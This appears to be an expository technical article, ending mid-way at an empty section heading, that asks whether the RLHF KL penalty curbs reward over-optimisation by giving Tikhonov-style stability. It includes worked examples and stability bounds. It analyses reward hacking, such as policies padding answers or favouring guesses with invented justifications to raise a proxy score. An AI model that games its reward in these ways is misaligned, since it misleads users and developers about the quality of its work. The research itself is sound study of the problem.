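# Does stability explain why the KL penalty resists reward over-optimisation? The KL penalty as a Tikhonov-style regulariser

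## Preference fine-tuning, the KL penalty and reward over-optimisation

Preference fine-tuning is a stage in training large language models. Developers take a model that already answers questions, collect people's judgements about which of two answers is better, and adjust the model to give more answers of the preferred kind. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Standard versions include a KL penalty, which keeps the model close to where it started. Without such a restraint, training tends to lead to reward over-optimisation, in which the score that training maximises keeps rising while the answers stop improving or get worse.

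The KL penalty is widely used, but it is less clear why it limits reward over-optimisation, to the extent that it does. One possible explanation is that it works like Tikhonov regularisation, which adds a squared-distance penalty to an ill-posed problem so that the problem has a single solution that varies smoothly with the data. Learning theory links smoothly varying solutions to good performance on new data. The KL penalty resembles the Tikhonov penalty, so it may work for the same reason.

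### From comparisons to a reward model

A prompt, x, is the text a user sends, and a response, y, is the model's full reply. A policy, π, is the language model viewed as a rule that assigns a probability π(y|x) to every possible response to a prompt. The reference policy, π_ref, is the model before preference fine-tuning. Developers keep a frozen copy of it for comparison throughout training.

Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides the basic pipeline into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect human preferences between responses and train a second model, the reward model, to predict them. Finally, the language model generates responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. OpenAI's InstructGPT of 2022, the template for much later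 work, used about 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for the reinforcement learning. Leading companies now use many more rounds of post-training, and much of the reward comes from automatic checks, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct. Learned reward models remain central to the preference stage.

The data consist of comparisons because people are poor at scoring responses. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, an early application of the method to language models, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) found that labellers struggled to give consistent fine-grained scores, and had them pick the best of four responses instead. These choices were still noisy. On sentiment and summarisation tasks, the researchers agreed with one another about 60% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. They agreed with the hired labellers 38% of the time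 on sentiment and 46% on summaries.

To get from choices to scores, developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model. It supposes that each response has a hidden quality r*(x, y), and that the chance of a person preferring y₁ to y₂ is

P(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x) = exp(r*(x, y₁)) / [exp(r*(x, y₁)) + exp(r*(x, y₂))] = σ(r*(x, y₁) − r*(x, y₂)),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function. A quality difference of 0 means a coin toss. A difference of 1 means that people prefer the better response about 73% of the time, and a difference of 2 means about 88%.

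The reward model r̂ is typically a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number for a prompt and response together. Developers fit it by maximum likelihood, adjusting its parameters to minimise the average of −log σ(r̂(x, y_c) − r̂(x, y_r)), where y_c is the response the labeller chose and y_r the one the labeller rejected. The formula depends only on differences between scores, so adding the same constant to the score of every response to a prompt does not change the predicted preferences. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) proves that it does not change the best policy under the KL penalty either.

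### The objective and its optimum

With r̂ in hand, training looks for the policy that maximises

E[r̂(x, y)] − β · KL(π‖π_ref).

The expectation runs over prompts from a training set and over responses that the policy itself generates. The positive number β sets the weight of the penalty. For a single prompt, the Kullback–Leibler divergence is

KL(π‖π_ref) = E_{y∼π}[log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))],

and the objective uses its average over prompts. The fraction inside the logarithm is the density ratio: how much more likely the policy makes a response than the reference does. The divergence is zero when the two policies agree and positive otherwise.

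The KL penalty uses KL(π‖π_ref), which averages over responses drawn from the policy π. The penalty is fairly small when the policy stops producing a response that the reference often gives, because that response drops out of the average. It is large when the policy often produces a response that the reference almost never gives, and infinite if the reference gives that response probability zero. The reverse, KL(π_ref‖π), would be infinite if the policy gave probability zero to any response that the reference can produce.

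In practice, nobody computes the average exactly. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual implementation, which estimates the penalty from the difference in log-probabilities at each token (a word or piece of a word). It applies this penalty token by token and adds the reward model's score at the end of the response.

Developers have given several reasons for the KL penalty. Ziegler and colleagues used it to keep some randomness in the policy, to stop the policy from moving too far from the range where the reward model is valid, and, in tasks where people judged only style, to keep the text coherent and on topic. Rafailov and colleagues also say that it keeps the policy near the region where the reward model is accurate, and add that it prevents collapse onto a single high-reward answer. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*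 (Tang, Chen and He, 2026) lists "improving stability" among the penalty's purposes, but there the phrase most naturally means that the training run behaves well, which is different from the solution varying smoothly with its data.

The objective has an exact solution, provided that the policy can be any probability distribution at all. Fix a prompt, divide the objective by β and reverse the sign. The task is then to minimise

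E_{y∼π}[log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) − r̂(x, y)/β].

Define a new distribution by reweighting the reference:

π_β(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r̂(x, y)/β) / Z(x), with Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) · exp(r̂(x, y)/β).

Dividing by Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to 1. Taking logarithms gives log π_ref + r̂/β = log π_β + log Z, and substituting this into the expression above turns it into

KL(π‖π_β) − log Z(x).

Z(x) does not depend on the policy, so only the divergence is left to minimise, and it reaches its minimum of zero exactly when π = π_β. Rafailov and colleagues give the full derivation and credit the result to earlier work. π_β is therefore the optimum of the objective, though a real network trained for a limited time only approximates it.

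A small example helps. Suppose a prompt has just three possible responses. A is a short correct answer, B is a fuller correct answer, and C is a long one that pads the same content with repetition. The reference policy gives them probabilities 0.700, 0.299 and 0.001. The reward model, which has seen almost nothing like C, scores them 1, 2 and 4. The formula then gives these optimal policies:

| Policy | A | B | C | Average r̂ | KL(π‖π_ref) |
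|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.700 | 0.299 | 0.001 | 1.30 | 0 |
| β = 10 | 0.678 | 0.320 | 0.001 | 1.32 | 0.001 |
| β = 1 | 0.457 | 0.530 | 0.013 | 1.57 | 0.14 |
| β = 0.25 | 0.004 | 0.091 | 0.905 | 3.81 | 6.04 |

The policy hardly moves from the reference when β is large, but when β is small, nearly all the probability goes to the response with the highest score, however rare it was under the reference. The change is quite sudden because the ratio between two responses' probabilities equals their ratio under the reference times exp(difference in r̂ / β). C starts out 299 times rarer than B and overtakes it once β falls below about 0.35. This makes β hard to choose. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β sometimes ended at quite different divergences, and in some experiments they adjusted β during training to hit a target divergence.

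### Proxy, true and gold reward

The score r̂ is the proxy reward. The true reward, r*, is the quality that developers want the proxy to measure, and nobody can observe it directly. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) call the difference r* − r̂ the "proxy gap" and connect it with Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

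Because human labels are expensive, experimenters often use a third quantity in place of r*. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human labellers with a reward model with 6 billion parameters. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and the researchers trained other reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on most of those labels. The large model's score is the gold reward, and the other models' scores are the proxies. The gold reward is easy to compute for any response, but this setup doesn't measure where the gold model departs from human judgement.

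Reward over-optimisation occurs when further training raises the proxy reward while the true reward stalls or falls. Gao and colleagues observed the gold reward first rising and then falling as they optimised against a proxy. The three-response example shows the same pattern if the padded answer C is worthless, with true rewards of 1, 2 and 0 for A, B and C. The average true reward is 1.30 under the reference, 1.32 at β = 10 and 1.52 at β = 1. It rises because the policy is moving from A to B and the reward model is right about both. At β = 0.25 it drops to 0.19, while the average proxy reward is at its highest.

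Longer answers are the most familiar symptom of over-optimisation in real systems. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on human preferences between answers to open-ended questions. The average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens. When the researchers compared answers of similar length, only about 2% of the gain in reward remained, so nearly all of the improvement, as measured by the reward model, came from writing more. On a set of technical questions, however, 53% remained. The researchers also trained a model with a reward based only on how close its answers came to a longer target length. Simulated judges preferred this model to the starting model 56% of the time, compared with 58% for the model trained on the learned reward.

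These results do not show that the answers got worse. Longer answers can be more informative, and Singhal and colleagues warn that their simulated judges may favour length as well. Later work suggests that at least some of the extra length does not improve performance. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, Li, Lou and colleagues (2026) multiplied the reward by a factor that shrinks as a response grows relative to others for the same prompt. They matched the performance of standard training with considerably shorter responses.

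### The argument from stability

The proposed explanation of the KL penalty's effect can now be written as three premises.

1. The KL penalty makes the learned policy stable: a small change in the data or the reward causes only a small change in the policy.
2. Stability bounds a generalisation gap, meaning the difference between average performance on the training sample and average performance on the distribution that the sample came from.
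3. That gap is what over-optimisation consists of.

If all three hold, the penalty limits over-optimisation because it stabilises the solution, and the resemblance to Tikhonov regularisation is more than a resemblance.

Each premise has some support. The closed-form optimum makes the claim about stability plausible, because a larger penalty coefficient β makes the policy less sensitive to changes in the reward. Raising one response's score by 0.1 multiplies its odds against any other response by exp(0.1/β), which is about 1.1 at β = 1 and 2.7 at β = 0.1.

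Learning theory has long used stability to prove generalisation, and Li, Yi and colleagues (2026) extend this approach to the KL-regularised objective in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*. They use uniform stability, which measures how much performance on any one prompt can change when a single training prompt is replaced. Under a linear model of reward and a condition on how well the training prompts cover the relevant features, they prove that the policy's shortfall from the best one shrinks roughly as 1/√n with n training prompts. Their learner has access to the true reward rather than a proxy, so the theorem cannot by itself support premise 3.

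Most of the support for premise 3 comes from the way people naturally talk about a policy having "overfitted" to its reward model. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) describe over-optimisation this way in the abstract of *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*. In the introduction, however, they call it "distinct from the classical concept of overfitting", because a fixed set of labelled responses cannot show what would have happened with responses outside it. Lambert distinguishes the two differently in *Over Optimization*, a chapter of the same book on RLHF. In overfitting, training and test scores measure the same task on different data, whereas in over-optimisation the policy does get better at what the reward model measures, but the reward model measures the wrong thing.

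Both remarks reflect a more general doubt about whether stability results carry over to policies. Learning theory developed these results largely for estimators, which are functions that a learner picks from a fixed class after seeing a sample. New cases keep arriving from the same distribution whichever function the learner picks. But a policy generates the responses that the reward model scores, so changing the policy changes the distribution too. Tang and colleagues describe the resulting mismatch, in which developers train the reward model on responses from earlier policies, or a mixture of them, and then optimise the current policy on its own responses. As the policy moves, it can reach regions where the reward model is less reliable, and further optimisation amplifies the errors there.

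Ziegler and colleagues worried about this in 2019, and they tried collecting fresh labels on the current policy's responses and retraining the reward model during policy training. On a task of summarising Reddit posts, labellers preferred the resulting policy 71% of the time to one whose reward model was trained only on the original model's responses. Fresh labels and retraining made no clear difference on the style tasks, possibly because those tasks need so little data.

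## Tikhonov regularisation and the route from stability to generalisation

The argument from stability draws on two fields that define stability differently. In inverse problems, a solution is stable if small measurement errors cause only small errors in the answer. In learning theory, an algorithm is stable if replacing one training example hardly changes how well its output performs on any given case. Tikhonov's squared-distance penalty gives both kinds of stability for much the same reason, but only the second kind leads to a theorem about performance on new data.

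### Ill-posed problems

An inverse problem involves inferring causes from measurements, such as recovering a sharp scene from a blurred photograph. In the simplest version, the measurements form a vector b = Ax + noise, where A is a known matrix and x is the unknown. In 1902, Jacques Hadamard named three conditions that make a problem well-posed: a solution exists, it is unique, and it depends continuously on the data. A problem that fails any of these conditions is ill-posed.

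The third condition is about noise, and an example with two unknowns shows the difficulty. Let A = diag(1, 0.01), so that the first measurement equals the first unknown and the second measurement is one hundredth of the second unknown. If the true x is (1, 1), perfect measurements would be (1, 0.01). If an error of 0.01 raises the second measurement to 0.02, solving Ax = b gives (1, 2), so a measurement error of 0.01 causes an error of 1 in the answer. An error of −0.01 would have given (1, 0).

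Strictly, this problem is well-posed, since A has an inverse and the solution changes continuously with b. But the inverse multiplies any error in the second measurement by 100. In an ill-posed problem, typically one with infinitely many unknowns, there may be no upper limit on how much an error is multiplied.

### Tikhonov's penalty

Tikhonov regularisation replaces the original problem with a different one:

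minimise over x: ‖Ax − b‖² + λ‖x − x₀‖².

The first term measures how badly x fits the data. The second measures how far x is from a reference point x₀, which the analyst picks before looking at the data. The positive number λ sets how much that distance counts. Andrey Tikhonov, a Soviet mathematician, proposed a restricted form of well-posedness in 1943 and the penalty in 1963, according to *Low Complexity Regularization of Linear Inverse Problems* (2014). Phillips developed a similar method for integral equations, and statisticians developed a similar idea called ridge regression, according to *Modern Regularization Methods for Inverse Problems* (2018).

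Many presentations set x₀ = 0, and the reference point then drops out of the formula. *Regularization of Nonlinear Inverse Problems* (2025) keeps it and describes it as a prior guess of the solution. For a diagonal matrix with entries aᵢ, its role is easy to see. The solution is

xᵢ = (aᵢ² · bᵢ/aᵢ + λ · x₀ᵢ) / (aᵢ² + λ),

which is a weighted average of the unregularised answer bᵢ/aᵢ and the reference x₀ᵢ, with weights aᵢ² and λ. In the example with λ = 0.01, the weights for the first component are 1 and 0.01, so the data decide almost everything. For the second component they are 0.0001 and 0.01, so the answer lies 99% of the way towards the reference. The error due to noise falls from 1 to about 0.01, but most of what the second measurement had to contribute goes with it.

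Whether this is a good trade depends on x₀. The table gives the estimate of the second component, whose true value is 1:

| Method | Noise of +0.01 | Noise of −0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 2.00 | 0.00 |
| λ = 0.01, x₀ = (0, 0) | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| λ = 0.01, x₀ = (0.9, 0.9) | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| λ = 0.01, x₀ = (3, 3) | 2.99 | 2.97 |

The three penalised estimates are equally stable, since reversing the noise moves each by 0.02, but their accuracy depends on the reference. The estimate is good with the reference at 0.9, about as wrong as the unpenalised estimate with the reference at 0, and about twice as wrong with the reference at 3.

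*Learning a regression function via Tikhonov regularization* splits the total error into two parts. The regularisation error comes from the pull towards the reference and grows with λ. The other part comes from errors in the data and shrinks as λ grows. For the second component in the example, suppose that the noise has mean zero and typical size σ, and that the truth lies at a distance d from the reference. The λ with the smallest average squared error is then σ²/d². With σ = 0.01, this λ is 0.01 if the reference is 0.9, and only 0.0001 if the reference is 0. A reference closer to the truth therefore justifies a heavier penalty, although knowing d exactly would nearly determine the truth without the data.

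The penalty produces a unique and stable answer because of the shape it gives to the objective. Call the whole objective J and its minimiser x̂. Then for every x,

J(x) − J(x̂) = ‖A(x − x̂)‖² + λ‖x − x̂‖².

*Data-driven Regularization for Inverse Problems* (2026) proves this identity for x₀ = 0, and shifting the origin extends it to any reference. The objective at any other point exceeds its value at x̂ by at least λ times the squared distance from x̂. x̂ is therefore the only minimiser, and a small change in the data cannot make a distant point the minimiser. Changing b moves the solution by at most 1/(2√λ) times the size of the change. At λ = 0.01 this factor is at most 5, compared with 100 for the unpenalised problem.

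This uniqueness depends on A being linear. For nonlinear problems, *Regularization of Nonlinear Inverse Problems* lists theorems showing that a minimiser exists, that it depends continuously on the data for a fixed penalty weight, and that it approaches a true solution as the noise vanishes if the weight is chosen suitably. But the misfit term in a nonlinear problem may have several local minima, and the penalised problem can have several minimisers.

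### Uniform stability

In learning theory, a learner receives a sample S = (z₁, …, zₙ) of examples drawn independently from a distribution D, and returns some ŵ, such as the coefficients of a prediction formula. A loss function ℓ(w, z) measures how badly w does on an example z. R(w) is the average loss over D, and R_S(w) is the average loss on S. The generalisation gap is R(ŵ) − R_S(ŵ). It tends to be positive because the learner chose ŵ to do well on S.

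The older approach, called uniform convergence, bounds the gap between R_S(w) and R(w) simultaneously for every w the learner might have picked, and therefore for ŵ. This works when the set of candidates is not too rich. Bousquet and Elisseeff (2002), in *Stability and Generalization*, developed an alternative that considers only what the algorithm returns. They built on work from the 1970s on nearest-neighbour classifiers, which copy the labels of the most similar training examples. These classifiers can produce such a rich set of functions that uniform convergence gives no useful bound, yet one training example has little influence on the result.

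Their central definition is uniform stability. An algorithm has uniform stability ε_stab if, for every sample S, every sample S′ that differs from S in one example, and every test point z,

|ℓ(ŵ, z) − ℓ(ŵ′, z)| ≤ ε_stab,

where ŵ and ŵ′ are the outputs on S and S′. Bousquet and Elisseeff removed an example instead of replacing it, but replacing one amounts to a removal and an addition, so this costs at most a factor of 2.

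The definition is strict because it covers every possible sample and test point, however unlikely. With a loss that only records right or wrong, uniform stability must be either 0 or 1. It is 0 if the algorithm returns the same classifier whatever the data, and 1 if some swap changes whether a prediction is right. Bousquet and Elisseeff avoided this problem by scoring classifiers with a loss that rises gradually as a prediction approaches the wrong side. They also noted that a stable algorithm cannot simply minimise its training error, and that a penalty makes it accept some extra errors on the sample.

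### How a strongly convex penalty gives stability

A function is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph. It is strongly convex if it curves upwards at least as fast as some fixed quadratic. The squared distance λ‖w − w₀‖² is strongly convex for any reference w₀, and so is its sum with any convex function. As in the inverse problem, the value of this sum at any point therefore exceeds its minimum by at least λ times the squared distance from that point to the minimiser.

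Suppose that the learner minimises the penalised training loss

Φ_S(w) = R_S(w) + λ‖w − w₀‖².

Suppose also that ℓ is convex in w and that moving w by a distance d changes the loss on any example by at most L·d. Then one example can move the solution only a little, by a proof similar to the one in *Learnability, Stability and Uniform Convergence* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and colleagues, 2010).

Replace the example zᵢ by z′, call the new sample S′, and let d be the distance between the two minimisers ŵ and ŵ′. Each minimiser beats the other on its own objective, so strong convexity gives two inequalities:

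Φ_S(ŵ′) − Φ_S(ŵ) ≥ λd² and Φ_S′(ŵ) − Φ_S′(ŵ′) ≥ λd².

Add them together. The two objectives share the penalty and n − 1 of the n examples, and all these shared terms cancel. What remains on the left comes only from zᵢ and z′:

(1/n) · [ℓ(ŵ′, zᵢ) − ℓ(ŵ, zᵢ) + ℓ(ŵ, z′) − ℓ(ŵ′, z′)] ≥ 2λd².

Each of the two differences in the bracket is at most L·d, so 2Ld/n ≥ 2λd², and therefore d ≤ L/(λn). A shift of that size changes the loss at any point by at most L times as much again:

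ε_stab ≤ L²/(λn).

With L = 1, a penalty weight of λ = 0.01 and 10,000 examples, replacing one example changes the loss at any test point by at most 0.01. Doubling either the penalty weight or the number of examples halves this bound.

Bousquet and Elisseeff prove a result for a KL penalty that parallels the one for squared distance. The learner chooses a probability distribution over a set of predictors, with a penalty of λ times that distribution's KL divergence from a fixed reference distribution. If no predictor's loss exceeds M, removing one example changes the average loss at any point by at most M²/(λn). The proof follows the same steps, except that the squared distance comes from Pinsker's inequality, by which the KL divergence is at least half the square of the total absolute difference between two distributions. This is the closest the classical theory comes to the KL penalty in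 preference fine-tuning, though the theorem covers estimators and not policies.

### How stability bounds the gap

The step from stability to generalisation takes only a few lines. Draw a sample S and one extra example z′ from the same distribution. The learner trained on S has never seen z′, so its average loss on z′ is its average loss on new data:

E[R(ŵ)] = E[ℓ(ŵ, z′)].

Now consider its loss on a training example, E[ℓ(ŵ, zᵢ)]. Because zᵢ and z′ are independent draws from the same distribution, exchanging their names changes no average. After the exchange the learner has trained on S′, the sample with z′ in the place of zᵢ, and is facing z′:

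E[ℓ(ŵ, zᵢ)] = E[ℓ(ŵ′, z′)].

Subtracting the second line from the first and averaging over all n positions gives

E[R(ŵ) − R_S(ŵ)] = (1/n) · Σᵢ E[ℓ(ŵ, z′) − ℓ(ŵ′, z′)] ≤ ε_stab.

Both losses on the right are for the same test point, and the two learners' training samples are identical except that only one includes that point. Uniform stability bounds the difference between these losses. The relation is an equality until the final inequality, so the expected gap equals the average effect of a swap. As Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out, this averaged kind of stability is therefore equivalent to a small expected gap.

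A small gap is only useful if the training loss is also low, and the penalty works against that. Let w\* be the best available choice and let D₀ be its distance from the reference w₀. Because ŵ minimises the penalised training loss, its training loss is at most that of w\* plus λD₀². Adding the bound on the gap gives

E[R(ŵ)] ≤ R(w\*) + λD₀² + L²/(λn).

The first extra term accounts for the loss from the pull towards the reference, and the second for the loss from sensitivity to the sample, the same trade-off as in the inverse problem. The two terms are equal at λ = L/(D₀√n), where they sum to 2LD₀/√n. Halving D₀, the distance from the reference to the best choice, therefore halves the bound on the learner's excess loss.

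A case with an exact answer makes the trade concrete. A learner sees 100 tosses of a fair coin, recorded as 0 or 1, and chooses one number w to predict the next toss. The loss is (w − z)² and the penalty is λ(w − w₀)². The expected gap works out at exactly 1/(200(1 + λ)), whatever the reference:

| Penalty | Expected training loss | Expected loss on new tosses | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2475 | 0.2525 | 0.0050 |
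| λ = 1, towards w₀ = 0 | 0.3106 | 0.3131 | 0.0025 |
| λ = 1, towards w₀ = 0.5 | 0.2481 | 0.2506 | 0.0025 |

Both penalties halve the gap. One improves the predictions slightly, but the other makes them much worse because it pulls w towards 0 when the best value is 0.5. The learner is stable here even without a penalty, because the loss is itself strongly convex.

### Bounds that hold with high probability

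A bound on the average gap over all possible samples is of limited use to someone who has only one sample, because the gap could be large and positive on some samples and negative on others and still average below ε_stab. Feldman and Vondrák (2019), in *High probability generalization bounds for uniformly stable algorithms with nearly optimal rate*, add a practical reason for wanting a stronger guarantee. Developers usually train many versions and keep the one with the best measured result, so the guarantee has to hold across all of those versions.

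Bousquet and Elisseeff proved a bound that holds with probability at least 1 − δ for a loss between 0 and M. The bound contains the term √n · ε_stab, and they noted that it is informative only if λ stays well above 1/√n. This rules out the λ of about 1/√n that balances the two quantities above. At that λ, ε_stab is also about 1/√n, so √n · ε_stab is about 1 and the bound does not shrink as n grows.

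Closing this hole took more than two decades. Feldman and Vondrak (2018), in *Generalization Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms*, replaced the term with one that depends on the square root of ε_stab. Their 2019 paper made the dependence linear, apart from logarithms. Bousquet, Klochkov and Zhivotovskiy (2019), in *Sharper Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms*, found a much shorter proof with a better result, and Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen (2026), in *Logarithmic-Free Moment and Generalization Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms*, removed the last factor of log n. The right-hand column below evaluates each bound for 10,000 examples, ε_stab = 0.01, M = 1 and δ = 0.01, leaving out constant factors:

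| Result | Bound on the gap | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Bousquet and Elisseeff, 2002 | (√n · ε_stab + M/√n) · √log(1/δ) | 2.17 |
| Feldman and Vondrak, 2018 | (√(M · ε_stab) + M/√n) · √log(1/δ) | 0.24 |
| Feldman and Vondrák, 2019 | ε_stab · log n · log(n/δ) + M · √(log(1/δ)/n) | 1.29 |
| Bousquet and colleagues, 2019 | ε_stab · log n · log(1/δ) + M · √(log(1/δ)/n) | 0.45 |
| Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen, 2026 | ε_stab · log(1/δ) + M · √(log(1/δ)/n) | 0.07 |

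A value above 1 guarantees nothing when the loss cannot exceed 1. The 2019 bounds are tighter than the 2018 bound for very large samples, but at 10,000 examples their logarithms still outweigh the improvement. The column also omits constants, and Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen's theorem multiplies ε_stab by 33 or more, so the column shows how the bounds compare in form, not how large a gap to expect.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues showed that a squared-distance penalty gives the best possible expected loss for convex problems, and conjectured that a high-probability version holds. Feldman and Vondrák proved this conjecture. With λ = log(n)/√n, the learner's loss exceeds that of the best choice by at most order log(n/δ)/√n, with probability at least 1 − δ. Their theorem also covers stochastic gradient descent, which is uniformly stable on smooth convex losses without any penalty.

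Uniform stability alone cannot give a much better bound than this. *A Tight Lower Bound for Uniformly Stable Algorithms* (2020) proves that a gap of order ε_stab + M/√n is sometimes unavoidable. *The Sharp Tail of Uniform Stability* (Dewasurendra, 2026) extends this to small failure probabilities with a regression problem whose gap matches the 2026 bound, up to constants, at every confidence level in the useful range. The learner in that problem is artificial and uses exponentially many features. A particular algorithm may well do better, but proving that it does requires some fact about the algorithm beyond its stability and the range of its loss.

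### Learning where uniform convergence fails

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues showed that stability can give generalisation guarantees where uniform convergence does not. Their example resembles the two-unknown inverse problem on a larger scale.

A learner is trying to find the centre of a cloud of points in a space with d coordinates. In each example, every coordinate is missing with probability one half, and the loss is the distance between the learner's guess and the point, counting only the coordinates present. Suppose every point lies at 0, so the guess 0 is perfect. If d is at least 2ⁿ, the chance that some coordinate is missing from all n training examples is more than 63%. With 10 examples, 1,024 coordinates are enough. When this happens, a guess with 1 in that coordinate and 0 everywhere else has a training loss of 0 but an expected loss of ½ on new examples.

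Uniform convergence therefore fails, since some candidate has a gap of ½. A learner that minimises training loss alone may return that candidate, because it is one of the minimisers. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues added a term with weight 0.01 to the loss, which makes a bad candidate the only minimiser. In infinitely many dimensions, the learner's expected loss then stays at ½ or more for any sample size, although the best possible expected loss is at most 0.01.

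Adding the penalty (λ/2)‖w‖² solves the problem. In the basic version of the example, moving away from 0 in a coordinate that never appeared in the data raises the penalty without lowering the training loss, so the learner keeps that coordinate at its reference value of 0. If λ shrinks at a suitable rate as the sample grows, the expected loss approaches the best possible. This holds for any distribution of points in the unit ball, including those where 0 is not the right answer. The bad candidate still exists and its gap is still ½, but the proof succeeds because stability concerns only the candidate that the learner returns.

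In this example, no hard limit on the distance from the reference works for every distribution if it is fixed in advance. If all the points lie at 0, the limit must shrink to 0 as the sample grows, and if they all lie at distance 1 in one direction, it must approach 1, whereas a single schedule for the penalty weight λ handles both cases. Textbooks often treat the penalty and the limit as interchangeable because, for any one dataset, each penalty weight corresponds to some maximum distance from the reference.

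Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues went on to prove, in a very general setting, that a problem is learnable exactly when some stable rule comes close to minimising the training loss. Stability alone is not enough. A rule that ignores its data and always returns the same answer is perfectly stable and has an expected generalisation gap of zero, but its answer may be useless. Tikhonov regularisation approaches such a rule as λ grows without limit.

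### What the route requires

The proofs above rest on four conditions.

1. The examples are independent draws from one distribution. The swap of zᵢ and z′ leaves the average unchanged only for this reason. If a dataset contained every example five times, replacing one copy would leave four in place. The effect of a single swap could look tiny while the true gap was up to five times as large.

2. The loss is the same function whatever the sample. The proof compares ℓ(ŵ, z′) with ℓ(ŵ′, z′) and attributes the whole difference to the change in ŵ. If the loss is itself learned from the sample, a swap changes the measuring instrument as well, and uniform stability of the learner does not limit that second change.

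3. Testing uses the distribution that produced the sample. Suppose that the coin in the earlier example lands on 1 with probability 0.9 during training and 0.5 afterwards. With plenty of tosses the learner settles near 0.9, with a training loss of about 0.09, and its loss on new tosses is about 0.41. More data would make it even more stable and would not narrow this difference.

4. The penalised objective is strongly convex in the quantity that the learner chooses. The penalty can supply the curvature if the loss is convex, but it can make up for only a limited amount of downward curvature. A neural network's loss is generally not convex in its weights, so the proof does not cover it, even with exactly Tikhonov's penalty on the weights. An objective can also be strongly convex in a model's output probabilities without being so in the weights that produce them.

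Even when all four hold, the theorem compares a loss on the sample with the same loss on new data. It does not cover whether the loss measures the right thing. Suppose a large set of prompts all behaved like the earlier three-response example at β = 0.25, where the policy nearly always gives the padded answer. The average proxy reward would be 3.81 on both the training prompts and new ones, so the generalisation gap would be zero, but the average true reward would be 0.19 on both.

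## How far the KL penalty is a Tikhonov penalty

The stability argument assumes that the KL penalty makes the learned policy stable. Without a penalty the policy is unstable, and an example with only two responses shows why.

### Choosing the best response is ill-posed

Suppose a prompt has two possible responses, with rewards of 1.00 and 0.99. Without a penalty, the best policy always gives the first response. Now suppose the reward model makes an error of 0.01 on each, so the scores become 0.99 and 1.00. The best policy now always gives the second response. The error has moved all of the probability, and if the rewards were closer together, an even smaller error would do the same.

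In Hadamard's terms, a solution exists, but when two responses tie for the highest reward, it is not unique and does not depend continuously on the reward. *The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) proves this for language models that choose one token at a time. The policy jumps at a tie whether the tie-breaking rule picks a single response or spreads the probability evenly. With an even spread over m tied options, an arbitrarily small bonus for one of them moves (m − 1)/m of the probability, which is 90% for ten options.

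The highest achievable reward has no such jump. If no score changes by more than 0.01, the best score cannot change by more than 0.01, so in the example the wrong choice lowers the reward by only 0.01. The jump matters when two responses earn nearly the same proxy reward but differ in a way the proxy does not measure. Xu gives the example of a reward that checks only the final answer to a problem. An honest derivation then ties with a guess that has an invented justification, and a short solution ties with a long one. A small bonus for a particular format, or a small penalty for length, can break such a tie and change the model's behaviour abruptly.

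The KL penalty removes the jump. Let β = 0.1, and let the reference policy give both responses a probability of 0.5. Under the optimal policy, the odds of the first response are then exp(0.01/0.1), or about 1.105 to 1, so its probability is 0.525. After the error, its probability is 0.475, so the error now moves 5% of the probability instead of all of it.

### The bound from reward to policy

The same holds for any number of responses and any reference policy. By the derivation of the closed-form optimum, the penalised objective with reward r, J_r(π), equals −β times the KL divergence of π from the optimal policy, plus a constant. The objective at any policy is therefore below its maximum by exactly β times that policy's KL divergence from the optimal one. Tikhonov's objective satisfies a similar identity with squared distance in place of the KL divergence, and the rest of the proof follows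 the one for uniform stability.

Let π be the optimal policy for a reward r, and π′ the optimal policy for a reward r′, with the same β and reference. Then

J_r(π) − J_r(π′) = β · KL(π′‖π) and J_r′(π′) − J_r′(π) = β · KL(π‖π′).

Add the two equations. The penalty terms on the left cancel, leaving

Σ_y [π(y) − π′(y)] · [r(y) − r′(y)] = β · [KL(π′‖π) + KL(π‖π′)].

Let ‖π − π′‖₁ be the total absolute difference between the two policies' probabilities, and ‖r − r′‖_∞ the largest difference between the two rewards on any response. The left-hand side is at most the product of these two numbers. By Pinsker's inequality, each divergence on the right is at least ½‖π − π′‖₁². So β‖π − π′‖₁² ≤ ‖π − π′‖₁ · ‖r − r′‖_∞, and dividing gives

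‖π − π′‖₁ ≤ ‖r − r′‖_∞ / β.

In the two-response example, the bound is 0.01/0.1 = 0.1 and the actual difference is 0.0999, so the bound is nearly tight. Without the penalty, the difference was 2, the largest possible.

Adding a constant to every score leaves the policy unchanged, so half the difference between the largest and smallest errors can replace ‖r − r′‖_∞ in the bound. This tightens the bound when the errors share an offset.

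Xu proves a version of this bound for entropy regularisation, the special case in which the reference policy is uniform. The token-by-token setting adds a factor of 1/(1 − γ), where γ < 1 is the discount on later rewards. At γ = 0.99, this makes the bound 100 times weaker. Treating the whole response as one choice avoids the factor. Nair (2025), in *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz*, proves a related result about the exponential reweighting that produces the policy. It implies here that no single response's probability can change by more than ‖r − r′‖_∞/(2β), and Nair shows that this constant is the best possible. In the example, the bound is 0.05 and the actual change is almost exactly that.

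### From one label to the policy

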